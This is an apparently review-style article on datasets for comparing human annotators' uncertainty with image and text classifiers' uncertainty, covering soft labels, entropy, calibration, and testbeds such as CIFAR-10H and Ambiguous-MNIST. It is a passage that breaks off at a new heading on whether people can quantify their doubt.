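# Diagnostic testbeds for comparing human and AI uncertainty

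## What it means for a model to be as uncertain as people are

A diagnostic testbed for uncertainty is a small, controlled dataset in which several people have relabelled each item in a way that records how unsure they are. Researchers use it to compare an AI model's uncertainty with people's on each item. The items are usually images or short texts, and the model assigns each one to a class from a fixed set.

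### One digit, two kinds of label

Suppose ten people look at a scrawled digit whose top does not quite close. Six read it as a 4 and four as a 9. A dataset can store these answers as a hard label or a soft label. A hard label puts all the probability on one class, here the 4, and discards the four votes for 9. A soft label spreads the probability over several classes, here 0.6 on the 4, 0.4 on the 9 and 0 on the other eight digits. *Eliciting and Learning with Soft Labels from Every Annotator* (Collins, Bhatt and Weller, 2022) represents both kinds as a list of numbers between 0 and 1, one for each class, that add up to 1. A hard label is the special case with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, which is why machine-learning papers also call it "one-hot".

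Entropy condenses such a list into one number for how spread out it is. If pₖ is the probability on class k, then

H(p) = −Σₖ pₖ log₂ pₖ

where the sum runs over all classes and a class with zero probability adds nothing. For the scrawled digit this gives 0.6 × 0.737 + 0.4 × 1.322, or about 0.97 bits. A hard label has an entropy of 0, an even split between two digits has exactly 1 bit, and an even spread over all ten digits has the maximum, 3.32 bits. (Many papers use natural logarithms, which only changes the unit.)

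A simpler measure is the share of people who did not choose the most popular label. Mickus, Sinha and Vázquez (2025) call it dissensus in *Your Model is Overconfident, and Other Lies We Tell Ourselves*, and note that it ignores how the minority voted. If the four dissenters had split their votes evenly among 9, 7, 1 and 6, dissensus would still be 0.4, but entropy would rise from 0.97 to 1.77 bits. However, entropy does not depend on which classes carry the probability, so a 60/40 split between 1 and 7 has the same entropy as a 60/40 split between 4 and 9.

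Calibration means that stated confidence matches how often predictions are right. *Understanding Model Calibration* (Pavlovic, 2025) uses the standard example of a weather forecast. If the forecast is calibrated, it rains on roughly 70% of the days with a 70% forecast of rain. A digit classifier gives a probability for each class, and researchers usually take the highest as its confidence. A calibrated classifier is right on about seven in ten of the images for which its confidence is 0.7.

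Calling an answer "right" assumes that every image has one correct label. A rain forecast can be checked against the next day's weather, but no later event settles whether the scrawl is a 4. The writer's intent could serve as the standard, but it may differ from what most people see. Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026), in *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*, point out that a digit written as a 7 is a 7 by its writer's intent even if most other people see a 1. The alternative standard is the human judgment distribution, which is the share of a population that would give each label to the item. Nobody can observe that directly, so a testbed estimates it from its own annotators' answers and uses the estimate as its reference distribution.

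### Disagreement and individual doubt

People's uncertainty about an image can mean disagreement, which is variation in the labels different people give, or individual doubt, which is how unsure one person is about their own answer. Researchers can easily record disagreement without capturing individual doubt.

Collins and colleagues give an extreme case in which every annotator is 51% sure that an image belongs to one class and 49% sure that it belongs to another. If the researcher asks each annotator for a single answer, they all name the first class. The resulting soft label has an entropy of 0, the same as for an image that nobody hesitated over. If the annotators report their probabilities instead, the average is 0.51 and 0.49, with an entropy just under 1 bit.

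People can also disagree without any of them being unsure. Six may be certain that the scrawl is a 4 and four certain that it is a 9, which gives 0.97 bits of entropy but no individual doubt. Averaging people's probabilities recovers the doubt that their labels leave out, but mixes it with disagreement. A soft label of 0.6 and 0.4 can come from two groups who are each certain of a different answer, or from ten people who are each 60% sure of the same one. Pavlovic and colleagues therefore record a separate score for doubt alongside the soft label. In their set of digits, the annotators agree on some images although a few of them reported being unsure. They disagree on others although nobody reported being unsure, which Pavlovic and colleagues attribute to annotator noise.

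Noise can make annotators disagree even when they have no doubts. Mickus and colleagues list bias, differences in expertise and differences in culture as other causes. They object that research on language models has often treated disagreement between annotators, randomness in the data and the difficulty of an item for a model as interchangeable. This matters for testbeds because a model whose uncertainty rises wherever annotators' votes split may be responding to real ambiguity in the items, or it may have learned the habits of a particular group of annotators.

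### Two readings of a model's probabilities

The model's output is ambiguous too. Suppose a classifier gives the scrawled digit a probability of 0.6 for 4 and 0.4 for 9. *Interpreting Predictive Probabilities* (Baan, Fernández and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two readings. On the confidence reading, 0.6 is the chance that the model's answer, 4, is correct. On the label-frequency reading, the output is a forecast that 60% of people would call the digit a 4 and 40% would call it a 9.

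Each reading comes with its own condition for a good model. Write X for an item and Y for its label. Let f(k; x) be the probability that the model gives to class k for a particular item x, let ŷ(x) be the class with the highest probability, and let c(x) be that highest probability. The confidence reading requires that

Pr( Y = ŷ(X) | c(X) = q ) = q, for every q between 0 and 1.

Among all the items on which the model's top probability is q, in other words, its answer is right in a fraction q of cases. If it makes 100 predictions with a probability of 0.9, 90 of them should be correct. The label-frequency reading requires that

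Pr( Y = k | X = x ) = f(k; x), for every class k and every item x,

where the left-hand side is the frequency with which people in some population would choose label k for that one item. The confidence condition concerns a whole collection of items and looks only at the top probability. The label-frequency condition applies to each item separately and to every class.

A model can satisfy either condition and fail the other. Suppose a model gives 0.7 to the 4 and 0.3 to the 9 on each of 100 images, and people unanimously label 70 of the images as 4s and the other 30 as 9s. The model's answer of "4" is right 70 times in 100, so its confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its forecast of human labels is wrong for every image. Now suppose people split 60 to 40 in favour of the 4 on each of 100 images, and a model outputs exactly those proportions. This model meets the label-frequency condition.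 But if the dataset holds only the majority label, the answer "4" counts as correct all 100 times at a confidence of 0.6, so the model looks badly underconfident in a calibration test.

That second case helps explain the title of *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (2022), an earlier paper by Baan, Aziz, Plank and Fernández. They showed that the usual calibration score ignores plausible variation in the labels people give individual items, and judged such scores unsuitable for tasks where those labels vary.

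A uniform prediction shows the ambiguity most clearly. Suppose the model gives every digit a probability of 0.1. On the confidence reading, its answer is no better than a random guess, and a sensible user would ignore it. On the label-frequency reading, the model has forecast that people will divide evenly over all ten digits, which could be exactly right for some smudges. The ten numbers don't show which reading applies, and the usual explanation of calibration doesn't help. Baan and colleagues quote published definitions under which an event with a probability of 70% should happen 70% of the time, and observe that the "event" could be either a person choosing the label or the model getting the answer right.

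Strictly speaking, the output probabilities of ordinary models perhaps represent neither the variation between people's labels nor the model's own risk of error. Baan and colleagues argue that the standard way of training text classifiers, which fits a single set of parameters to one label per item, does nothing to make a model represent its own errors. It could teach the model how people's labels vary, but only if the training data show that variation, and most datasets record one label per item. They recommend reserving the output probabilities for variation between people and estimating the risk of error by other means, such as a separate module that predicts mistakes.

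On testbeds that score a model against a reference distribution, a model counts as being as uncertain as people if its probabilities match how often people chose each label. A model can therefore do well on one of these testbeds and still be poor at flagging its own mistakes.

### Uncertainty in the data and uncertainty in the model

Machine learning has an older, similar distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or ambiguity in the data, and more training data does not reduce it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model has not learned, and more data should reduce it. According to Baan and colleagues, the confidence reading treats the model's output as epistemic uncertainty, while the label-frequency reading treats it as aleatoric.

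The entropy of a network's output cannot show on its own whether an input is ambiguous or unfamiliar. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues, 2021) trained networks on a mixture of ordinary handwritten digits and synthetic ambiguous ones, then tested them on pictures of clothing, which they had never seen. Entropy was low for clear digits and high for ambiguous ones. For clothing it ranged from low to high and overlapped with the values for digits, so an auditor who saw only a high-entropy output could not have known whether the input was an ambiguous digit or a piece of clothing.

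A common remedy is to train several networks separately and compare them. Suppose each network splits its probability for an image evenly between 4 and 9. Their average is also an even split, with an entropy of 1 bit, and every network gives the same ambiguous prediction. Suppose instead that half the networks put all their probability on 4 and half put it all on 9. The average is the same, but the whole bit now comes from differences between the networks. Researchers take the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the individual predictions as the epistemic part of the uncertainty. This is 0 in the first case and 1 bit in the second. The same subtraction, applied to annotators who report probabilities, would separate disagreement between annotators from each annotator's own doubt.

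The two terms are useful but imprecise. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2024) objects that researchers use them for more than two distinct quantities, and that the subtraction can give a very inaccurate estimate of how much uncertainty further data would remove. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) proves that the two categories don't cover all uncertainty, because some uncertainty survives any amount of further data of the same kind but disappears after one observation of a different kind.

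### What makes a dataset a diagnostic testbed

Performance benchmarks rank systems. Their builders want many items that represent a task, and they treat a higher score as progress. Diagnostic testbeds help explain why models behave as they do, so their builders keep most things fixed and vary one. Pavlovic and colleagues describe their digits as a controlled environment for studying human and model uncertainty. They say the digits do not replace large benchmarks and that a high score on them is not a proxy for real-world reliability.

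The dataset and the networks trained on it are small. It has 5,530 greyscale images of 28 by 28 pixels, and the main experiments take eight to ten hours on one laptop. Images of digits also lack some complications of natural photographs, such as objects that partly hide one another. The dataset deliberately covers easy, ambiguous and hard cases instead of being a random sample. This makes it informative about difficult images, but the average score doesn't measure how a model would do on everyday handwriting, where most digits are easy.

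Several studies had found that models trained on soft labels from people did better than models trained on the original hard labels, but they had not separated two possible causes. Re-annotation spreads probability over several classes, and for some images it also changes the most probable class (a mode shift), which may simply correct a mistake in the old label. To separate these effects, Pavlovic and colleagues give every image an additional hard label, the new majority choice. Comparing models trained on the old hard labels with models trained on the new ones measures the effect of mode shifts alone. Replacing the new hard labels with the soft ones then measures the additional effect of spreading probability.

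### From CIFAR-10H to the digit testbed

CIFAR-10H, introduced in *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust* (Peterson, Battleday and colleagues, 2019), became a model for later datasets. It uses the test images of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny colour photographs in ten categories such as cat, dog, truck and ship. Peterson and colleagues argued that a network that mistakes a dog for a cat has arguably learned more than one that mistakes it for a truck, yet accuracy measured against hard labels counts both errors alike. A single label per image is the ideal training target only if every other label has zero probability, and human answers show that this is often false.

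They picked CIFAR-10 because researchers were still developing leading classifiers on it and its test set was small enough to re-annotate completely. Its low resolution, 32 by 32 pixels, also helped, because people make so few errors on sharp photographs of distinct objects that a modest number of answers would reveal little. The dataset also contained many images close to the boundary between categories.

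The 2,571 participants in CIFAR-10H, recruited through the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk, each categorised 200 images, 20 from every category. For each image they clicked one of ten labels arranged around it, as quickly and accurately as they could but with no time limit. The positions of the labels varied between participants. An obvious image appeared every 20 trials to check attention, and the 14 people who scored below 75% on these were excluded, leaving 511,400 judgments on 10,000 images, an average of 51 per image and never fewer than 47. Because participants had to choose a single label each time, CIFAR-10H records in detail how people disagreed about an image but not how unsure each person was.

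A language dataset, ChaosNLI, followed a year later. For *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference Data?* (2020), Nie and colleagues collected 100 new judgments on each of 4,645 English items. Natural language inference broadly means deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They drew the items from the development sets of three existing collections, which researchers use to check a model while they build it, and deliberately favoured items on which the original annotators had disagreed. Model accuracy fell from about 0.9 to 0.5 as agreement between people declined, so a model with a good overall score could still be close to guessing on contested items. *Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) uses the dataset to test how closely language models' probabilities match human judgments.

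In 2022, Collins and colleagues relabeled 1,000 CIFAR-10 images to record the doubt that people could not express when they had to choose a single label. For the new dataset, CIFAR-10S, 248 participants gave probabilities for the one or two most likely labels and ruled out the impossible ones. Each answer took considerably longer than choosing one label, but about six people per image produced soft labels broadly similar to those in CIFAR-10H, which used 51 people per image.

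The digit testbed of 2026 combines these strands. Pavlovic and colleagues took images from MNIST, a standard collection of 70,000 handwritten digits, and from the synthetic ambiguous digits of Mukhoti and colleagues. About six annotators per image answered "yes", "no" or "unsure" for each of the ten digits. A model had already computed soft labels for the synthetic images. Labels that come from a model or from the process that generated the item are called synthetic labels, and they cost far less than human ones.

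The auditors chose their sources to find out whether a model's confidence drops on the same images that make people hesitate, and whether it does so only after training on labels that record the hesitation. They also want to know whether synthetic labels can replace human ones, as developers increasingly assume when they automate labelling. Mickus and colleagues report that matching human and model uncertainty is now an explicit aim in many language applications. It is debatable whether this aim is always desirable, but the practical hope is only that a system will signal caution on the cases where people would be cautious too.

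## Choosing and making ambiguous items

A testbed can show whether a model is uncertain where people are only if it contains items that people are uncertain about, and most standard datasets contain very few. Weiss, García Gómez and Tonella (2022) looked for such items in MNIST for *Generating and Detecting True Ambiguity*. They ran an ordinary classifier over the 10,000 test digits and inspected by eye the 300 with the highest output entropy. Only 18 looked possibly ambiguous, and only a few of those clearly so. If the test set contains no others, a random sample of 500 images would include about one possibly ambiguous digit.

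Such a sample would be nearly useless. The annotators would agree on almost all of the 500 images, so the reference distribution for each of those images would have an entropy of 0. A classifier that was certain about everything would match the annotators almost perfectly, because the one or two images that could reveal its overconfidence would barely affect the average. With six annotators per image, the researcher would pay for 3,000 judgments to learn about one or two digits.

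The search also shows why high model entropy is a poor guide to human doubt. Weiss and colleagues rejected 282 images. Some were not valid digits, and others were readable digits that the classifier could not confidently assign to one class. A classifier's decision frontier, the boundary where its prediction switches from one class to another, is specific to that classifier, so an image can lie on the frontier and still be obvious to people.

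Researchers have therefore tried more careful ways of selecting images from existing data, and several ways of making new ones. (Some testbeds for vision-language models use paired text and image items, which a later section covers.)

### Selecting digits by how a network learns them

Pavlovic and colleagues picked their digits with dataset cartography, a method that Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues (2020) devised for large text collections in *Dataset Cartography*. The method follows each item through training instead of looking only at the finished model's output. An epoch is one pass through the training data. After every epoch e, the researcher records pₑ, the probability that the network now gives to the item's label in the dataset. The item's confidence is the mean of these probabilities over all E epochs,

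μ = (1/E) Σₑ pₑ

and its variability is their standard deviation,

σ = √( (1/E) Σₑ (pₑ − μ)² ).

Suppose a network trains for five epochs and gives one image's label the probabilities 0.2, 0.7, 0.4, 0.8 and 0.4. The image's confidence is the mean of these, 0.5, and its variability is their standard deviation, about 0.22. Swayamdipta and colleagues call items with high variability, like this one, "ambiguous". A second image, whose label gets 0.90, 0.97, 0.98, 0.99 and 0.99, has a confidence of 0.97 and a variability of 0.03, which makes it "easy to learn". Items with low confidence and low variability, which the network gets wrong throughout, are "hard to learn". Most items in the text datasets they mapped were easy to learn.

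For the digits, Pavlovic and colleagues trained a simple network with one hidden layer and sorted the images by these thresholds:

| Region | Confidence | Variability in MNIST | Variability in Ambiguous-MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | above 0.7 | below 0.125 | below 0.1 |
| Ambiguous | 0.3 to 0.7 | above 0.125 | above 0.1 |
| Hard | below 0.3 | below 0.125 | below 0.1 |

Pavlovic and colleagues trained for only 5 epochs on MNIST, because with longer training the easy majority would have converged completely and made the difficult minority harder to identify. The synthetic digits needed 20 epochs before the regions became stable. The variability thresholds also differ between the two datasets, because the researchers adjusted them until each region held enough images. As a result, "ambiguous" has a slightly different meaning in each half of the testbed.

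They then sampled from all three regions. In a preliminary test, LeNet, a small network often used for digits, reached about 95% accuracy with 150 training images per digit, so they required at least 150 easy images of each digit for training. The MNIST part has 2,131 images for training and 457 each for validation and testing. The synthetic part has 1,738 for training and 373 each for validation and testing. They also considered ARDIS, a set of digits from historical Swedish documents, but LeNet learned all 7,474 of its images easily, which left too few difficult ones.

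It is less clear how the three regions relate to human judgements. Swayamdipta and colleagues checked this on SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs in which five people had labelled each development item. Agreement between the annotators was high where the network's confidence was high, and often low where confidence was low. Once confidence was known, variability added little information about agreement. This is awkward for the digit testbed, whose ambiguous region includes only images with high variability. If a network gives an image's label a steady probability of 0.5, the image falls into none of the three regions, even though a network that had learned that the image was evenly ambiguous between two digits would give that probability.

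Many labels in the hard region are wrong. Swayamdipta and colleagues changed 1% of the labels in WinoGrande, a set of about 40,000 commonsense puzzles, and retrained the network. The altered items moved towards low confidence. The team then trained a simple detector to find wrong labels from confidence alone, and two team members relabelled 100 of the original items without seeing the detector's output. They found that 67% of the flagged items were mislabelled or ambiguous, compared with 13% of the others. On SNLI the figures were 76% and 4%. A testbed that deliberately samples hard items will therefore probably contain more wrong labels than the dataset it came from, and re-annotation will cause more mode shifts than it would in a random sample.

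Using a model to choose the items on which models are then tested introduces a bias. The hard region consists of items that one network failed on, and networks of a similar design are likely to fail on them too. One of the three networks that Pavlovic and colleagues audited has a single hidden layer, like the network used for selection, so it may be at a disadvantage in a comparison with LeNet. The bias matters less for their main question, because they answer it by comparing the same network on the same images after training on different labels.

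This kind of selection can also miss digits that the network reads confidently but people do not, because it places them in the easy region. Finding these digits requires people to annotate easy images too, which is a good reason to include some.

The choice of network can also affect which items are selected. When Swayamdipta and colleagues repeated training on WinoGrande from five random starting points, each measure correlated at 0.75 or higher between runs. A different network design produced a similar map overall, but individual items could move to another region. ChaosNLI instead chose items by earlier human disagreement. This avoids the dependence on a model but requires a first round with several human labels per item, and MNIST has only one label per image.

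### Decoding blends of two digits

Generating new items gives more control over how ambiguous they are. Mukhoti and colleagues made Ambiguous-MNIST with a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers, called its latent code, and then rebuilds the image from that code. They combined the codes of two different digits in some proportion and decoded the result. Blending the codes of a 4 and a 9 can produce a single shape between the two, whereas blending their pixels would lay one digit over the other.

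The labels came from an ensemble of ready-made MNIST classifiers. Each image received several labels, drawn at random according to the ensemble's probabilities, so an image with probability 0.6 for 4 and 0.4 for 9 would get about six 4s in ten draws. Many blends look like no digit, so Mukhoti and colleagues filtered them out using the ensemble's epistemic uncertainty, meaning how much its classifiers disagreed. They then sampled within each class to keep a wide range of entropies. The dataset has 60,000 training and 10,000 test examples, but the training set contains only about 6,000 distinct pictures because the same picture recurs with different labels.

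This method controls which digits are blended and how widely the entropies spread. However, nobody wrote the resulting digits, and classifiers decided both which images were usable and how ambiguous each one was. Weiss and colleagues object that it is circular to use the dataset to test monitors, which are programs that flag inputs a network is likely to get wrong. The images may be unusually easy to flag for a monitor that works like the classifiers that selected them, and unusually hard for one that works differently.

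Mukhoti and colleagues discarded the classifiers used for labelling and trained new networks. Whatever their design, the new networks also gave the ambiguous images high entropy. This is good evidence that the ambiguity carries over to other networks, but it does not show that people would see it too. When Pavlovic and colleagues re-annotated a subset, the most probable label changed for about 33% of the images.

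Weiss and colleagues built an alternative generator, AmbiGuess, which takes its labels from a component of the autoencoder and needs no separate classifier. In their tests, it produced truly ambiguous images more reliably than the method of Mukhoti and colleagues. But Pavlovic and colleagues rejected its digits because most looked like half of one digit's pixels combined with half of another's, and the top class typically had a probability of around 0.55. Weiss and colleagues wanted to test whether a monitor detects ambiguity, which requires unmistakably ambiguous images, while Pavlovic and colleagues wanted to compare AI and human uncertainty, which requires images that cover the full range of ambiguity and could pass for handwriting.

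### Mixing pixels in known proportions

The simplest way to make an ambiguous image is to average two photographs. In mixup, a common training technique, the pixels and the labels are blended in the same proportion λ:

x̃ = λxᵢ + (1 − λ)xⱼ

ỹ = λyᵢ + (1 − λ)yⱼ

Here xᵢ and xⱼ are the two images and yᵢ and yⱼ their hard labels. A mixture of 75% dog and 25% aeroplane gets a soft label of 0.75 dog and 0.25 aeroplane. The second equation assumes that people would see the mixture in those proportions. Collins, Bhatt and colleagues (2022) tested this assumption in *Human-in-the-Loop Mixup*, with 159 participants in three experiments on CIFAR-10 photographs. They released the participants' answers as the H-Mix dataset.

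In the first experiment, researchers mixed each of 249 pairs of photographs in proportions from 0 to 1, in steps of 0.1. They told 70 participants the two classes being mixed and asked which mixture 100 other people would see as half and half. Forty-five participants stepped through the mixtures in order, starting near one end or the other, and the other 25 saw all the mixtures at once in shuffled order. The average choice was close to the true midpoint, but individual choices often were not. For 101 of the 249 pairs, the choices under at least one version of the task were off by 0.15 or more, but only 9 pairs were off by that much under every version.

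The second experiment reversed the question. Collins and colleagues made 2,070 mixtures, 46 for each of the 45 possible pairs of classes, using proportions of 0.1, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9. They showed the mixtures to 81 participants, named the two classes and asked for the proportion and a confidence rating, again phrasing the question in terms of what other people would say. At least two participants judged each image.

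When perceived proportion was plotted against true proportion, the median answers followed a roughly S-shaped curve rather than the straight line that mixup assumes. They changed little near the pure classes and quickly around the middle. Psychologists have found similar curves for vowels, faces and three-dimensional shapes, because people tend to perceive a gradual series as a few distinct categories. The median for an even mixture was still about even, but answers for individual images could be far off. On average, participants judged one even mixture of a bird and a cat to be 99% bird, and one of a car and a bird to be 87% car. They judged a mixture of 25% dog and 75% aeroplane to be 42% dog.

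Confidence fell as the mixtures became more even, averaging 0.79 when one image made up 90% of the mixture, 0.72 at 75% and 0.63 at an even split. People were also less confident when CIFAR-10H annotators had disagreed about both original photographs. The ambiguity of the originals did not significantly affect the gap between the perceived and true proportions, so it remains unclear why that gap is so large for some mixtures. Carelessness is probably not the main reason, because participants' estimates typically moved by only 0.03 when they saw an image a second time.

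In the small third experiment, eight people saw 100 mixtures, with two people judging each image, and could name any of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. On average, they put 38.3% of the probability on classes that were not in the mixture, perhaps because a horse blended with a ship, for example, may look like neither. Some of this probability may also come from the scoring rule, which spread a little over every class a participant had not ruled out.

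H-Mix gives the experimenter exact control over the proportions, but no camera would produce the resulting images. It also shows that knowing how an image was mixed is not enough to know what people will see in it. A label of 0.5 and 0.5 correctly describes how the computer made the bird and cat image but is badly wrong about what people saw. The photographs are tiny and hard to read even before mixing, so the mismatch could be smaller with sharper ones. Each pair of classes also has only 46 mixtures, and for a few pairs the perceived proportion did not rise steadily with the true one.

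Collins and colleagues then tested whether the human answers made better training labels. They trained two kinds of network on 7,000 ordinary photographs plus the 2,070 mixtures, and measured how well the networks predicted the labels people had given other photographs in CIFAR-10H. Networks trained with mixup's own labels had a cross-entropy of 1.65 (lower is better). Replacing the true proportions with perceived ones raised it to 1.78. When the researchers also spread probability over all ten classes for mixtures that participants had been unsure about, it fell to 1.48. They had tuned the amount of spreading on separate photographs, and their main comparison does not include mixup labels softened by a constant amount. Some of the gain may therefore come from softer labels in general rather than from knowing which images made people unsure.

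### Steering images to a classifier's frontier

Averaging two images doesn't guarantee that the result will be ambiguous to any model. In *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) instead generated digits on the decision boundaries of five classifiers, hoping that people would also disagree about them.

Their generator is a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes a little of it at each step until an image remains. At every step, the researchers also nudged the image in the direction that reduced a loss. The loss uses the cross-entropy between a target distribution q and a classifier's output p,

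CE(q, p) = −Σₖ qₖ log pₖ

which is smallest when p equals q. Their first method, uncertainty guidance, uses one classifier:

L = CE(q, p(x))

The target q puts 0.5 on each of two chosen digits, say 3 and 7, so the process ends with an image that the classifier finds evenly balanced. The other method, controversial guidance, uses two classifiers with different targets:

L = CE(q₁, p₁(x)) + CE(q₂, p₂(x))

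Here q₁ assigns all its probability to 3 and q₂ assigns all of its to 7, which produces an image that the two classifiers confidently classify as different digits.

Methods like these tend to produce unreadable noise unless they are constrained further. Wei and colleagues trained the diffusion model on MNIST, which pulled the images towards real handwriting. They also asked people whether each of about 20,000 earlier synthetic images was a digit, and trained a network to predict the share who would say yes. Its predictions correlated with the human answers at 0.80, and they used the network to steer the generator and discard images that scored 0.5 or less. Images from uncertainty guidance had to have a probability above 0.4 for each of the two most likely digits. For controversial images, each classifier had to give its intended digit a probability above 0.9.

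This left 20,000 images, half from each method. In an online experiment, 400 people each completed 500 trials. They saw one image at a time and chose a digit from 0 to 9, with no time limit. Ten of each person's trials showed check images, and the researchers excluded the 154 people who scored below 70% on these. The dataset, variMNIST, has 116,715 answers from the remaining 246 people on 19,943 images, or about six answers per image.

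Wei and colleagues counted an image as a success if at least 80% of the answers went to the two intended digits and each digit got at least 10%. They recorded a bias if nearly everyone chose the same intended digit, and a failure if more than 20% of answers went elsewhere. Successes and biases together made up almost 80% of the images. But with only six answers per image, five votes for 3 and one for 7 count as a success, and the single vote could be accidental. Entropy, which measures the spread of answers, was close to 0 for about half the images. People mostly agreed on these, even though one classifier had found them evenly balanced or two had read them in opposite ways.

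Success also depended heavily on which two digits were paired. More than 35% of images succeeded for the pairs 1 and 7, 1 and 2, and 4 and 9, but fewer than 3% did for 1 and 8, 2 and 9, and 7 and 8. A classifier has a decision boundary between any two digits, but people apparently confuse only some pairs. The method therefore controls what the classifiers output but only sometimes makes people unsure. As with Ambiguous-MNIST, the images also depend on the particular networks used to make them. Wei and colleagues then fine-tuned classifiers on the human answers, and a later section reports the results.

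### Taking frames from videos

The least artificial approach is to collect images that are unclear for ordinary reasons. Published photographs are rarely unclear, because people choose shots that show their subject well. In *Ambiguous Images With Human Judgments for Robust Visual Event Classification*, Sanders, Kriz and colleagues call this reporting bias and address it by using video frames. People select videos for the content of the whole clip, so individual frames may be blurred, badly framed or show only part of the scene.

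Their dataset, SQUID-E, covers 20 kinds of event, such as weddings, protests and medical procedures. For each kind they collected 100 videos, most of them from YouTube, and took six frames from each video, for a total of 12,000 images. To avoid picking six similar frames, they sampled 36 at even intervals, sorted them into six clusters with an image-recognition network and kept the most typical frame of each cluster. A model therefore helped choose these images too, but for variety rather than difficulty, so the circularity is much weaker than in variMNIST.

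Annotators rated 1,800 of the frames from 0% to 100% for how likely each was to have come from a video of a named event, with six ratings per frame. The average rating was 95% or higher for only 16% of the frames in one version of the task and 19% in the other, so the set has plenty of doubtful cases. Ratings from different people had a rank correlation of 0.67. When five of the annotators rated some of their frames again five months later, the new ratings correlated with the old ones at 0.79. Part of the variation between people therefore reflects changes in each person's own ratings over time.

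Because the event in the video is known, researchers can also check whether an answer is right. But they can't set how ambiguous a frame will be, or vary one cause of ambiguity while keeping the others fixed. A frame may be ambiguous because it is blurred, because the important object is at the edge, or because the annotator doesn't recognise a Japanese wedding. Taking a frame out of its video is also slightly artificial, since a person at the event would have seen what came before. Knowing the event doesn't tell researchers what people perceive in the frame, just as knowing a mixing proportion doesn't tell them what people perceive. For example, the correct label for a dark frame from a wedding video is "wedding", but no viewer could be expected to give it.

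### Duplicates and leakage

Generated datasets often contain the same image more than once. Pavlovic and colleagues found no exact duplicates in MNIST and 126 in ARDIS. They removed 1,392 duplicates, almost 12% of the files, from the version of Ambiguous-MNIST they used, leaving 10,608 images. In three of their four candidate datasets, some images appeared in both the training and the test data (leakage). They considered only the 10,000 training images from the digits of Weiss and colleagues because the test images overlapped with them.

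Leakage inflates accuracy in any dataset, but it is especially harmful when measuring uncertainty. A network that has trained on an ambiguous digit may remember the label and answer with high confidence. The auditor would then record either overconfidence or good agreement with people, depending on the label. Duplicates within the test set do less damage, but they waste annotators' time and give some images extra weight in every average.

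Pavlovic and colleagues removed only exact duplicates, so two blends of the same 4 and 9 in almost the same proportion could have ended up on opposite sides of the split. Near-duplicates are likely in any set whose images come from shared sources. Sanders and colleagues acknowledge that SQUID-E probably contains some frames that are too similar, and many of the mixtures in H-Mix come from the same pair of photographs. Splitting the data by source is safer because it keeps everything made from one pair of images, or taken from one video, on the same side. Sanders and colleagues did this when they trained models on SQUID-E, taking training and validation frames from different videos.

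## Asking people how unsure they are

The question annotators answer strongly affects what a testbed records about an ambiguous image. Suppose an annotator thinks the scrawled digit is probably a 4, with perhaps a 30% chance of being a 9. Each of the five common question formats turns this opinion into different data.

| Format | The annotator's answer | What the format loses |
|---|---|---|
| One forced choice | 4 | The doubt about the 9 |
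| Numerical probabilities | 70% for 4, 30% for 9 | Little, if people can put accurate numbers on their doubt |
| Yes, no or unsure for every digit | Yes to 4, unsure about 9, no to the rest | How much likelier the 4 seems |
| Overall confidence rating | 4, 70% sure | Which other digit the annotator had in mind |
| Response time | 4, after a pause | Why the annotator paused |

A forced choice is quick, which let CIFAR-10H collect about 51 answers per image. A confidence rating adds only one question. *Improving annotator selection in Active Learning* (2025) reviews several studies that attached such a rating to each label, including one by Calma and colleagues in which the ratings helped more when more of the labels were wrong. The rating works best with two classes, where any doubt about one must favour the other. If someone is 70% sure of one of ten digits, the remaining 30% could belong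 to any of the other nine. Software can also record response time alongside any answer with almost no extra effort.

CIFAR-10S uses numerical probabilities and the digit testbed uses yes, no or unsure. Both let an annotator say which classes they are hesitating between.

### Probabilities from every annotator

Collins and colleagues built CIFAR-10S to find out whether a few detailed answers could replace many quick ones. They took the 886 photographs with the highest entropy in CIFAR-10H and added 114 that people had found clear, so that most participants would see some of each. They recruited participants through the crowdsourcing site Prolific, all of whom lived in the United States and spoke English as their first language. Each saw 25 different photographs and two repeats.

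Participants typed a probability between 0 and 100 for the most likely label and, optionally, for a second one, then ticked the labels they could rule out. Collins and colleagues asked for at most two probabilities because about 77% of CIFAR-10H images had probability on only two labels. The probabilities did not have to add up to 100. If someone gave 70% to "truck" and 20% to "automobile", the researchers could spread the remaining 10% over the classes they had not ruled out.

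This produced 6,200 answers, with roughly 8.5 times fewer annotators per image than CIFAR-10H. The entropy of the new labels had a correlation of 0.596 with the entropy of the old ones, so differences in one account for a little over a third of the variation in the other. That result is hard to judge, because with a perfect correlation researchers would have learned nothing new from the probabilities about which images are ambiguous. Some of the mismatch should be doubt that a forced choice conceals. For one vehicle, CIFAR-10H had nearly all its probability on "automobile", while the new annotators also gave some to "truck". But with only six people per image, there is also sampling noise, and the correlation can't separate it from hidden doubt. Choosing mostly high-entropy images also narrowed the range of entropies, which tends to lower a correlation.

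Using fewer annotators did not save time. The median answer took 32 seconds, against about 1.8 seconds for the same images in CIFAR-10H. Six detailed answers per image therefore took about 192 seconds, while 51 quick ones took about 92, not counting the practice trials that CIFAR-10H participants completed first. Collins and colleagues call the extra time a significant limitation. They think the format is most useful in fields such as medicine, where suitable annotators are hard to recruit and a researcher may prefer to ask a few people for more detail.

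A shorter question might keep much of the benefit. Collins and colleagues simulated one by keeping only each annotator's top two labels and splitting the probability evenly. Networks trained on the full answers did slightly better, but the margins of error overlapped. They estimated that the shorter question would cut the time per image from 192 seconds to about 77, assuming that each part of the original answer took equally long.

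### Can people put numbers on their doubt?

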